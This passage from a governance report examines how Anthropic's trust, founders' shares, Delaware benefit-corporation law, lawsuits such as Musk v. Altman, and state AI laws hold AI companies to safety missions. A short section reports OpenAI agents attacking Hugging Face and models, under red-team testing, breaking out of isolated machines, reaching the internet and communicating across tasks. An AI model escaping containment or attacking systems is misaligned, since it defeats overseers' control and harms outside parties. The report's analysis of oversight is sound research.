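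The share sale then changed the balance of power between investors and founders. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Public investors can't do so alone because the founders outvote them. Stokel-Walker likewise reports that changing the structure requires substantial agreement among several groups. If this is right, the power to overrule the trust, which began as a protection for investors, now belongs mainly to the founders and employees.

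If the trust's share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, Anthropic's directors would still have a public benefit corporation's duty to balance profit with other interests. But the new holder could elect directors who gave profit most of the weight.

### If public investors turn against the board

Suppose the board holds back a profitable model for six more months of testing, and Anthropic's share price falls by a third. A group of investment funds decides that the directors have become too cautious.

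The funds could vote against the three directors whom the trust does not elect, but the founders' 50.1% would keep those directors in office. A shareholder proposal to release the model would fail for the same reason. A hostile bidder who bought every Class A share would have 49.9% of the general votes and no influence over the trust's four seats. If the founders were deadlocked, the investors could win the other three seats but would still be a minority on the board.

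They could also sell their shares. This would not remove anyone, but if it lowered the share price, raising money would become more expensive for Anthropic and its employees' shares would be worth less. The board could resist this pressure as long as the founders, the trustees and most of the staff supported the delay, a protection Twitter did not have when Elon Musk made his offer.

### If the trust turns against the founders

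Suppose Dario Amodei wants to release the model and the trustees think it is unsafe. They cannot forbid the release, but they can ask the four directors they elected to vote for a delay. Those four would outvote the other three. If one of the four sided with Amodei, the trust could remove that director and elect a replacement, and the founders' Class F share would have no vote on the change. A board majority could also replace the chief executive.

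This assumes that the decision reaches the board in time. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. If executives can release it themselves, the trust may only be able to punish the decision afterward. OpenAI's safety committee is better placed to prevent a release because it can halt one directly. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. In October its two members were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both directors elected by the trust, who could at least warn the trustees early.

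The founders would respond by asking the employees to help them overrule the trust. Almost all of OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman in 2023, and Anthropic's employees also own shares that a release might make more valuable. They might still support the trust, particularly if their own tests had shown that the model was dangerous. Safety researchers would know more about the danger than investors do, which is a good reason to give employees this role, but employees are a weaker safeguard if the founders are popular and the evidence is unclear.

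If the trustees expected to lose a dispute with the founders, they might accept a compromise or say nothing, and outsiders would never learn of the dispute. No conflict between the trust and the founders has become public. The two groups may agree about safety, or the trustees may have avoided disagreements they could not win.

### Guardians who do too much

People who doubt the trust usually worry that it is too weak, but Fried and Reiter also worry that its trustees have power with too little accountability. They describe Anthropic's trustees and the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit as mission guardians, who can put the mission ahead of investors' profit, and call them "agents without principals". Investors did not choose these guardians and cannot dismiss them for doing a bad job of benefiting humanity. A company can reward managers for raising profit, but it has no comparable way to reward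 guardians for benefiting humanity.

Such people could be too cautious. In the release example from the start of the report, if the chance of an accident were 0.05% instead of 1%, releasing the product would earn shareholders almost $2 billion and do $2.75 billion more good than harm overall. A guardian who blocked the release would make both investors and the public worse off.

Fried and Reiter worry most about guardians who harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they intended. They call this "Ben & Jerry's risk". When the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, the American ice cream company, in 2000, it agreed to appoint only two of the eleven directors and let the other nine choose their own successors. These nine independent directors were responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever controlled finances and operations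 and appointed the chief executive.

The two sides kept their disagreements private for about two decades. In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the territories that Israel has occupied since 1967. Israeli law did not allow its local licensee, Avi Zinger, to sell in Israel while refusing to sell in the territories, so Ben & Jerry's said it would not renew his licence at the end of 2022. Its chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, also promised that the company would stay in Israel in some other way, and the board publicly objected.

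At least six American states told their pension funds to sell their Unilever investments. New York's fund held $111 million in Unilever shares. Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving Zinger the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. Directors had wanted to end those sales, but their actions helped to make them permanent. The board sued Unilever twice. In 2025 Unilever separated its ice cream brands into a new company.

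### What two failures can prove

Fried and Reiter find only three companies where guardians could override investors in pursuit of a mission sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They leave out Patagonia and Bosch because those companies have no outside investors of this kind. They also leave out Hershey, which a trust controls, and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, which a foundation controls, because the controllers' missions largely agree with investors' interests. Two of the three companies had a public crisis. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that this does not show guardians will always fail, but still advise investors to treat such companies as risky.

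The sample is weaker than two failures out of three suggests, because a crisis gets into the newspapers and a quiet success does not. Ben & Jerry's independent directors say they stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Vermont in 2008, which would have devastated the local economy. If they are right, the arrangement did what its designers intended at least once during those two decades. Part of Unilever's loss in 2021 may also have had other causes, since the company released disappointing results at about the same time. (Fried has disclosed serving as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

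Ben & Jerry's directors also failed partly because they had too little power. They could object to a licence in the name of the brand, but Unilever controlled the business and could give the rights away. Anthropic's trust elects a majority of the board that oversees the whole company, so nobody above the board could reverse a decision in the same way. The dispute could be read as a case for giving guardians clear authority over the decisions they are responsible for, rather than for letting investors dismiss them.

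The directors did win some concessions in a December 2022 settlement. Unilever agreed to pay $5 million to humanitarian and human rights groups and to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers, though the directors later accused it of breaking these promises. Fried and Reiter are right that the directors failed in their main aim, but the directors may also have valued taking a public stand.

OpenAI is the more important case for AI companies, but Fried and Reiter's reading of it is open to question. They say the directors dismissed Altman in 2023 apparently at least partly because they believed the safety mission demanded it. OpenAI's outside review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, which also leads ordinary boards to dismiss chief executives. If the review was right, the crisis is an example of directors handling a dismissal badly, and is weaker evidence of the dangers of caring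 too much about humanity.

The result partly fits their pattern. The directors lost, and several safety researchers later started companies that could compete with OpenAI. But investors suffered no lasting loss. An employee share sale had valued OpenAI at about $86 billion in 2023, and when the company restructured in October 2025, the Foundation's 26% alone was worth about $130 billion. The nonprofit also kept control of the business and gained a committee that can halt releases.

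Fried and Reiter regard Anthropic's original override as a "kill switch" that protected investors from the trustees. They concede that trustees whom investors can dismiss are less able to protect the public. They wrote in May 2026, before the founders received their Class F share. The founders can now block most of what investors might want, so the override protects investors less than it did when Fried and Reiter praised it, and it may instead protect the founders from the trust.

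### Why others expect profit to win

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, predicts nearly the opposite. It extends Hart and Zingales's idea to AI companies that have tried to shut out stock market pressure, and concludes that a drift towards profit may be inevitable. It gives particular attention to employees paid in shares, whom it calls "superstakeholders". A board can't ignore its engineers as it can a distant investor, because it needs them to build models, and they may care more about the value of their shares than about the mission.

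Fried and Reiter also cite Gad Weiss, who points out that investors who provide money in stages can demand concessions before each payment, that large technology partners can use their influence for their own ends, and that a founder the company can't do without can resist safety measures. They also cite Ronit Levine-Schnur and Moran Ofir, who argue that directors with a public mission are usually backed by neither shareholders nor money, which makes their influence "largely symbolic".

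Anthropic's structure addresses only part of this argument. A hostile buyer cannot take over the company while the Class F share exists, which for now rules out the kind of takeover Hart and Zingales described. But the company still needs money. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, compared with $131 billion of cash before the share sale and revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue. Directors who hold back a major product would have to consider how the company will pay for that computing power, even if no shareholder can vote against the decision.

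The events at OpenAI in 2023 fit amoral drift at least as well as they fit Fried and Reiter's theory. The directors had full legal authority, but lost because the staff could leave for Microsoft. Ben & Jerry's also fits amoral drift, because the parent company eventually got the sales it wanted. The two theories are compatible. Guardians may act rashly because they answer to nobody, and then lose because everyone with money or skills opposes them. It would be evidence against both theories if the trust stopped a very profitable release for a good reason, kept its power afterwards and left Anthropic able to pay its bills, but that has not happened, at least in public.

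### What Anthropic says in its defence

The trust's designers called it a "modest experiment" that the company could correct as it learned, which is a fair reply to anyone who expected a guarantee. Nobody had tried this arrangement before, and trustees with unlimited power might have made serious mistakes that no one could undo. A way to overrule them was a reasonable precaution in 2023. That precaution becomes harder to defend as the stakes grow, which is presumably why the designers wanted the majority needed to overrule the trustees to rise.

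Anthropic defends the founders' votes in a similar spirit. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported before the sale that the votes protect the founders from outside shareholders. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), another reprinted Reuters report, quotes the company's claim that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Google's founders said much the same in 2004. Anthropic has added checks that Google did not have. A trust elects most of its board, no single founder controls the Class F vote, and its directors have a legal duty to consider the public.

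However, the founders would still hold their votes if their judgment failed. Shareholder pressure is dangerous mainly when investors want to move faster than is safe. The founders might want that too, because they compete with OpenAI and believe the world is better off if Anthropic leads. The trust is the only body inside the company that could stop them, and it may not survive a fight in which the employees side with the founders.

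People who have worked with the trust speak well of it. When Zachary Robinson stepped down as a trustee, he said in a statement published by Anthropic that he was impressed by how far its commitment to safety had endured as the company grew. Bernanke, whose appointment Anthropic announced in June 2026, said the company had created a unique structure to try to make AI's benefits far outweigh its risks. Both know more about the trust than outsiders do, but they were unlikely to criticize it in the company's own announcements.

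### What investors agreed to

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its filing, disclosed the directors' balancing duty and described the trust's role as helping to ensure that Anthropic "responsibly balances its goals". This is a weaker commitment than OpenAI's exclusive safety clause. But Anthropic bluntly warned that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes or elections of directors.

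Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wanted investors to see a normal business with an inspiring mission. A plainer statement might have lowered the price investors would pay, but it would have helped the directors later. Shareholders who had read that Anthropic might give up tens of billions of dollars for safety could hardly raise Milton Friedman's objection that it was spending their money against their wishes.

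The warnings Anthropic did give do not seem to have put investors off. On 17 November it planned to sell 825 million shares at between $70 and $78 each. A day later Anthropic (2026) announced it was selling 980 million at $83, and the banks running the sale then took up an option on 147 million more. The buyers may have thought a reputation for safety would attract customers, or they may equally have expected amoral drift and judged that the mission would rarely cost them much.

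The price of Anthropic's shares also matters for OpenAI. In June, Fried told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change their 2025 agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price. OpenAI would find that request harder to justify now that investors have paid more than Anthropic's initial asking price for shares that give them almost no control.

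## Who can hold a company to its mission

Anthropic's public investors accepted that they would have little control over the company, and the people its models might harm have even less. A duty to humanity benefits billions of people, but Delaware law doesn't let any of them sue a public benefit corporation's directors just because a decision hurt them. Someone else has to enforce the mission, and they need the legal power to act, enough information to know that the directors have failed, and a reason to pay for a lawsuit.

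### Shareholders

Under Section 367 of the Delaware Code, shareholders can sue over the balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of the company. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, $2 million in shares is also enough, and that is less than 2% of any company worth more than $100 million.

| Company | Smallest holding that can sue | Fraction of the company |
|---|---|---|
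| Listed, worth $50 million | $1 million | 2% |
| Listed, worth $1 billion | $2 million | 0.2% |
| Listed, worth $1 trillion | $2 million | 0.0002% |
| Unlisted, worth $852 billion | $17 billion | 2% |

The last row shows OpenAI at the valuation given in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, only a few investors such as Microsoft are likely to own $17 billion of its shares, and they are unlikely to sue to make it less profitable. If OpenAI goes public, the threshold will fall to $2 million. At Anthropic, $2 million bought about 24,100 shares at the sale price, and 200 people with $10,000 of shares each could sue together. A stock market listing may put more pressure on a company's mission, but it also lets many more people sue over that mission.

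Shareholders who sue on the company's behalf must normally have owned shares when the directors made the decision. A charity therefore can't read about a dangerous release and then buy shares to challenge it.

The larger problem is that shareholders have little financial motive to sue. Suppose an investor with $2 million in a $1 trillion AI company sues to stop a release that would earn the company $30 billion. If the lawsuit succeeds, the investor's shares lose about $60,000 of expected value, and any damages the directors pay would normally go to the company. Only an investor motivated by concern for the public would bring the case. That investor would also start with little evidence, because the company chooses what goes into its report to shareholders and the 2025 law narrowed shareholders' right to inspect its records.

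Nevada, where Elon Musk's xAI incorporated, follows a model statute that lets directors, as well as shareholders, sue a benefit corporation for failing to pursue its mission. The company can also give others the right to sue by naming them in its articles, so a founder there could give that right to a safety charity. But a company can drop its benefit status, as xAI did without announcing it, which would end that right.

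### The first ruling on PBC directors

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013, but no court there ruled directly on the duties of PBC directors until July 2026, according to Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. The case, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, concerned MPower Financing, which helps international students pay for their education.

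Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) recounts the facts. MPower was running short of cash, and its lenders required it to have at least $17 million by the end of January 2025. Two funds that already held about $109 million of its debt and a quarter of its shares offered a rescue loan. In return, the funds could convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round in 2021. Conversion would raise their stake to about 85%, and they could name a majority of the board. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the committee had not looked hard enough for a better deal.

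In an ordinary company, the Revlon rule would have required the directors to seek the best price. The judge, Nathan Cook, held that the rule does not apply to directors of public benefit corporations, because the law tells them to balance shareholders' returns against other interests. The ruling gives much stronger legal support to a board that accepts a slightly lower bid from a buyer who will keep the safety team.

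Cook dismissed the lawsuit because the shareholders had complained only about money and had not alleged that the committee failed to inform itself about the students or the public benefit. He also held that a decision loses legal protection for being unreasonable only if it amounts to waste, which is very hard to prove. Cooley points out that MPower's directors won because nobody alleged a failure to balance, and that the record did not show they had balanced anything. Cook left open whether courts should look more closely at a PBC's sale of control.

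The ruling makes it safer for directors to protect the public, but it does little to help anyone prove that they failed to. Cooley advises boards to record that they considered all three interests, and a board with good lawyers can produce such minutes whatever its real priorities are. The investors who brought this first case wanted a better price. A lawsuit from shareholders who think a board has neglected the public would test the mission more directly.

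### Attorneys general

The attorneys general of Delaware and California can also enforce OpenAI's mission. They supervise its nonprofit and can hold it to the commitments they obtained in 2025. Because they can demand documents, they have far better information than most shareholders do.

Whether the attorneys general of California and Delaware are willing to act depends partly on politics. Both are elected, have many other cases to pursue, and may not want to drive away a large employer. Delaware also relies heavily on fees from companies that incorporate there. But California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, which seeks an injunction and civil penalties, suggests that a state will sometimes confront a company it has already made an agreement with.

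No attorney general has this role at Anthropic, because a PBC is not a charity and Anthropic has no nonprofit parent. A state could still sue it, like any company, for deceiving customers or breaking a safety law. Delaware's attorney general can also ask a court to revoke the certificate of a company that abuses its powers, but a court would be very unlikely to do this just because directors gave profit too much weight. OpenAI has a public enforcer because it began as a charity. If it had started as a PBC, the two states would have had much less power to demand changes.

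### Musk v. Altman

People who donate to a charity on the understanding that their money will serve a particular purpose usually have little power to enforce that purpose. Musk donated $38 million to OpenAI in its early years and left its board in February 2018. In August 2024 he tested the limits of a donor's power by suing OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in a federal court in California. Microsoft later became a defendant.

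Musk originally made 26 claims, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed three that he had brought on the nonprofit's behalf, because he had no legal right to represent it. He could still sue over his own gifts. He mainly argued that the gifts had created a charitable trust, which would have obliged OpenAI to use them only for the purpose he gave them for.

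In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's planned restructuring while the case continued. She was unsure whether Musk had the right to sue, but wrote that if a trust existed and OpenAI had broken it, fairness would "certainly tip towards plaintiffs". Lovely's *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* read this as a sign that the claim could succeed if the right person brought it. OpenAI dropped that version of the restructuring two months later.

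Musk's demands changed shortly before the trial. In January 2026 he asked for more than $100 billion for himself. His expert had taken the value of OpenAI's business, multiplied it by the nonprofit's share, and multiplied the result by the portion he attributed to Musk's contributions. The money would have come from the charity whose mission Musk said he was defending. In April he asked instead for the defendants' gains to go to the charity. He also wanted the court to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, remove Altman and Brockman as officers, reverse the 2025 restructuring and supervise OpenAI's future product releases and fundraising. OpenAI objected that he was again trying to sue on the nonprofit's behalf, and that in California only another director, enough members or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a charity's director.

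The trial began in Oakland on 27 April. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes 2015 messages in which Altman asked Musk for $30 million over five years. Musk replied that governance was "critical" because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Altman later wrote that he planned a nonprofit focused on developing AI safely and distributing it widely. Musk's lawyers argued that these messages set the terms of his gifts and that OpenAI broke them by moving its staff and technology into a business in which Brockman now has a $30 billion stake. His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the business to a museum gift shop that had taken over the museum and sold the Picassos.

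OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations specific enough to create a trust, and that OpenAI had spent the money years earlier. They said he had wanted to control a for-profit version himself and sued only after starting a competitor. They also pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth about $200 billion, which made the nonprofit one of the world's richest charities.

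Both sides accused each other of caring too little about AI safety, but Gonzalez Rogers kept most of that dispute out of the trial and would not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. She said a federal court might one day hear a case about AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial".

The jury had to decide two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and first considered whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to bring the trust claim. Musk said he did not realise OpenAI had broken the trust until Microsoft invested $10 billion, around the end of 2022. OpenAI replied that his direct donations stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit business in 2019. Gonzalez Rogers had twice declined to end the case on this point before trial, because the two sides disputed the facts.

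On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late on both claims. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it immediately. She dismissed both claims and the related claim against Microsoft, and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding.

Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jury stopped at the first question on its verdict form. No court has therefore decided whether Musk's gifts created a trust or whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict substantive because it showed that Musk had held back his claims to use them against a competitor. That overstates the verdict, because the jury found only that Musk sued too late, not why he waited. The verdict also doesn't show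 that Musk came close to winning, since he might also have lost on the questions the jury didn't reach.

Musk called the result "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court had not ruled on an appeal by early December. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor at Syracuse University, said it was unclear whether a court would ever reach the main issues.

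Time limits on lawsuits are fair to defendants, who may lose documents and witnesses, but they work badly for disputes about a company's mission. A company usually drifts from its purpose through many small decisions. A donor who sues after the first one may not have convincing proof of a breach, but may miss the deadline by waiting for it.

Musk's lawsuit was also unusual in ways that make it a poor model for others. Few donors could afford such a suit, and Gonzalez Rogers called the trial "a gigantic irony" because Musk owned a rival AI company that would gain if OpenAI lost. A competitor can make true claims but may prefer remedies that damage the company to ones that serve the mission. Most AI companies also have no donors. OpenAI's later backers were investors who expected a return, as Anthropic's were from the start.

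### Employees

Employees usually know more than any shareholder or donor about whether a company is following its safety promises. They have no general right to enforce its mission, but they can sometimes help people who do. In 2025, for example, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Musk's case, arguing that nonprofit control was essential to the mission.

Employees can also report a company to the authorities. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in large cases, but its job is to protect investors. A company that has openly warned investors about catastrophic risks has probably not deceived them, even if it takes those risks recklessly. An employee who reports a public danger may get no reward and lose a well-paid job.

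### The case for relying on outside law

All these enforcers are weak, which is a good reason to want the government to set the rules. Leo Strine, the former chief justice of Delaware, makes that argument in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025). He points out that companies have profited from dangerous new products many times, including tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded petrol. He warns against believing that AI is so new that society should trust its developers.

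Strine argues that shareholders often recover more than they invested from companies that never pay for the damage they do. He rejects as "nonsense" some scholars' argument that shareholders profit only after a company has met everyone else's legitimate claims, so its profits show that it has met them. He compares business to a badly refereed football match, in which even the cleanest players start to foul to keep up. On this view, it is unrealistic to expect one company's directors to show restraint if the law lets its competitors do as they like.

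Strine would begin with strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its AI causes even if it was careful. A company could not excuse itself by saying it did not understand how its model worked. Later, the law might allow a defence for companies that could prove with reliable evidence that their AI was safer than human judgment alone. If a company used a poorly funded subsidiary to avoid liability, courts would follow the chain of ownership to a company that could pay, and would hold individual investors liable if none could.

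Shavell's problem is that some defendants cannot pay, and that last proposal deals with it more directly than ordinary liability does. It would make investors much more careful about which AI companies they funded. But even investors probably could not pay for the worst disasters, so the law would still have to require precautions in advance.

People who want duties inside the company reply that legislators learn about new dangers late and that companies lobby them to do nothing. Strine agrees about the lobbying. He would require a supermajority of shareholders to approve a company's plan for political spending, and would ban companies from giving to partisan committees. But the same legislatures would have to pass these limits, so his remedy depends on legislators resisting the influence it is meant to curb.

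Internal duties can also work faster than outside rules. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the tests that led to the July 2026 attack weeks before any regulator had heard of them. Strine accepts that such decisions matter, and he wants boards to have a committee that understands the company's main technology, to see for themselves how its AI works, and to encourage employees to raise concerns. He treats these practices as an addition to strict outside rules, which seems right, since a board that ignores the practices usually faces no penalty until something goes wrong.

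### What the new state laws can enforce

Strine wrote before California passed SB 53, the first American state law aimed at catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models. The law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a policy for managing those risks. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also bars materially misleading statements about these risks. It protects employees who assess them from retaliation and requires large developers to give those employees an anonymous way to report concerns. Only the attorney general can seek fines, which can reach $1 million per violation.

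New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but requires reports within 72 hours. The version the legislature first passed also banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that removed the ban. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), says SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. Those audits could give the public a check on companies' own accounts of their safety work, which neither a PBC's report to its shareholders nor a published safety policy provides.

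These laws come closer than a mission clause does to the clear, enforceable set of responsibilities that Adolf Berle asked for in 1932. A prosecutor only has to show that the company missed a reporting deadline or broke its own published policy, not that its directors gave humanity too little weight. The prosecutor also doesn't have to own shares, and so doesn't risk losing an investment by winning the case.

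But the laws leave the hardest decision mostly to the company. In the release example from the start of the report, a developer covered by SB 53 would have to explain how it assesses the risk of a catastrophic accident and what it does to prevent one. If its policy accepted a 1% chance and it followed the policy honestly, it could probably release the product without breaking that law. OpenAI's exclusive safety clause would normally rule out the same release, but it is harder for outsiders to enforce than the law.

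The fines are also small. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A company that cared only about money might pay the fine and carry on, but Delaware's rule against breaking the law for profit would let shareholders sue its directors, whether or not the company had a public mission.

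## What AI companies have given up, and whether it helps when rivals continue

The new state laws leave most decisions about risk to AI companies. Several companies have turned down money or delayed a product, saying they were protecting the public. They usually had commercial reasons as well, and often a rival was ready to take over the work.

### Google's weapons pledge

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. That October Google also withdrew from bidding for a military cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could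 not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required government certifications.

Maven was worth about $9 million to Google at first. Leaked emails suggested that this might grow to $250 million a year, which was less than 0.2% of the parent company's revenue in 2018. Losing many of its AI engineers could easily have cost Google more. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over much of the work, and by 2025 its Maven contract had a ceiling of almost $1.3 billion.

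Google dropped the ban in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI division, and James Manyika, another senior executive, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Five months later the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The ban had lasted more than six years, but it was only a published principle, so nobody outside the company could enforce it.

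### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic risked much more in early 2026. The Pentagon was already using Anthropic's Claude models on classified networks and wanted permission to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Dario Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons, though he did not rule them out permanently. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with what AI can piece together from data the government can legally buy.

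Amodei rejected the Pentagon's final terms on 26 February. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued, and its finance chief told a court that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation made under a different law.

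The refusal had some commercial benefits. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend, and many engineers at rival companies publicly supported Anthropic. But the company could not have counted on these benefits, and it could have avoided the risk by signing. It kept growing despite any business it lost. Of the decisions discussed here, this is the clearest example of a company accepting a serious commercial risk for a public reason.

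Within hours of Anthropic's refusal, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said that its contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. But it had accepted use for all lawful purposes, and critics doubted that its limits added much to existing law. Sam Altman conceded that the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI soon added stronger wording on surveillance. Anthropic may therefore have improved the terms of OpenAI's contract, even though it could not stop the Pentagon from finding another supplier.

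### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at exploiting flaws in software, and decided not to sell it to the public. It gave access to about fifty organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. It called this Project Glasswing and promised up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic said its own safety policy had not required the restriction.

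Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The delay also made commercial sense, because the organisations in the project were valuable customers, the announcement brought a lot of publicity, and a wave of attacks by Claude's users could have ruined the company's reputation.

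In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though its advantage in finding them was less clear. If so, attackers probably could not have bought the same ability elsewhere right away, and the delay gave defenders a real head start. The same sacrifice would have achieved very little if a rival had been a week behind.

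OpenAI had done something similar in 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for nine months. Altman now calls this "a misplaced worry" but says it led OpenAI to release models step by step and learn from each one. The harm OpenAI feared didn't happen, but that alone doesn't make the precaution unreasonable, because a company that holds back a model only when it is certain of harm will usually do so too late.

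### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 followed security failures of its own. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it suspended reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. RL is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI also put its largest planned RL run on hold. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new security work brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it covered. Not For Private Gain notes that the largest run restarted on 28 August, ten days after OpenAI announced the hold.

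In September a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company now trains these models without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. When OpenAI set its strongest models to attack the new barriers, they found ways out of isolated machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between separate tasks, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The work also benefited outsiders because OpenAI disclosed a flaw in widely used software, as Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.

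It is unclear whether the nonprofit's safety committee was involved in the pauses. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and the committee oversees their decisions.

A company that cared only about profit might also have paused, because another attack could have brought lawsuits and frightened customers before OpenAI's planned share sale. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing training can free computers for paying customers, although OpenAI did not give that as a reason. Politics may also have mattered. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI announced the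 delay of its GPT-6.1 Astra model the day before AI executives were due to meet Trump.

Anthropic did not join the August pause. A few days before OpenAI announced it, Anthropic had cited a 186-page risk report and argued that its own safeguards made a slowdown unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI does not seem to have lost much ground by pausing. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, partly because Astra impressed customers. Any damage to OpenAI's research could take longer to appear, and pauses of about two weeks are weak evidence of whether the company would accept a six-month delay.

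### The argument that someone worse would do it

People who work on dangerous technology often say that if they stopped, someone less careful would take their place. OpenAI's leaders made a version of this argument in 2023 when they explained why they were building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They expected it to make the world much better, and they thought trying to stop its creation would itself be risky and difficult.

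Suppose a rival working alone has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe. A more careful company is deciding whether to enter the market. If it builds the most powerful system first, the chance is only 2%, and it expects to be first half the time. But competition makes both companies hurry, which adds *r* percentage points to the risk. If the careful company enters, the total risk is

½ × 2% + ½ × 3% + *r* = 2.5% + *r*

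If it stays out, the risk is 3%. Entering therefore makes people safer only if racing adds less than 0.5 points. More generally, if the careful company leads with probability *q*, and the risks are *c* when it leads and *d* when its rival does, entering helps only if

*r* < *q*(*d* − *c*)

Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer:

| The careful company's risk when it leads | How often it leads | Racing must add less than |
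|---|---|---|
| 2% | Half the time | 0.5 points |
| 2% | A quarter of the time | 0.25 points |
| 2.6% | Half the time | 0.2 points |
| 2.6% | A quarter of the time | 0.1 points |
| 3% | However often | 0 points |

If racing adds 0.3 points, for example, the company should enter under the assumptions in the top row and stay out under all the others. To help, the company has to be more careful than its rival, be ahead often enough for its care to matter, and avoid making everyone hurry.

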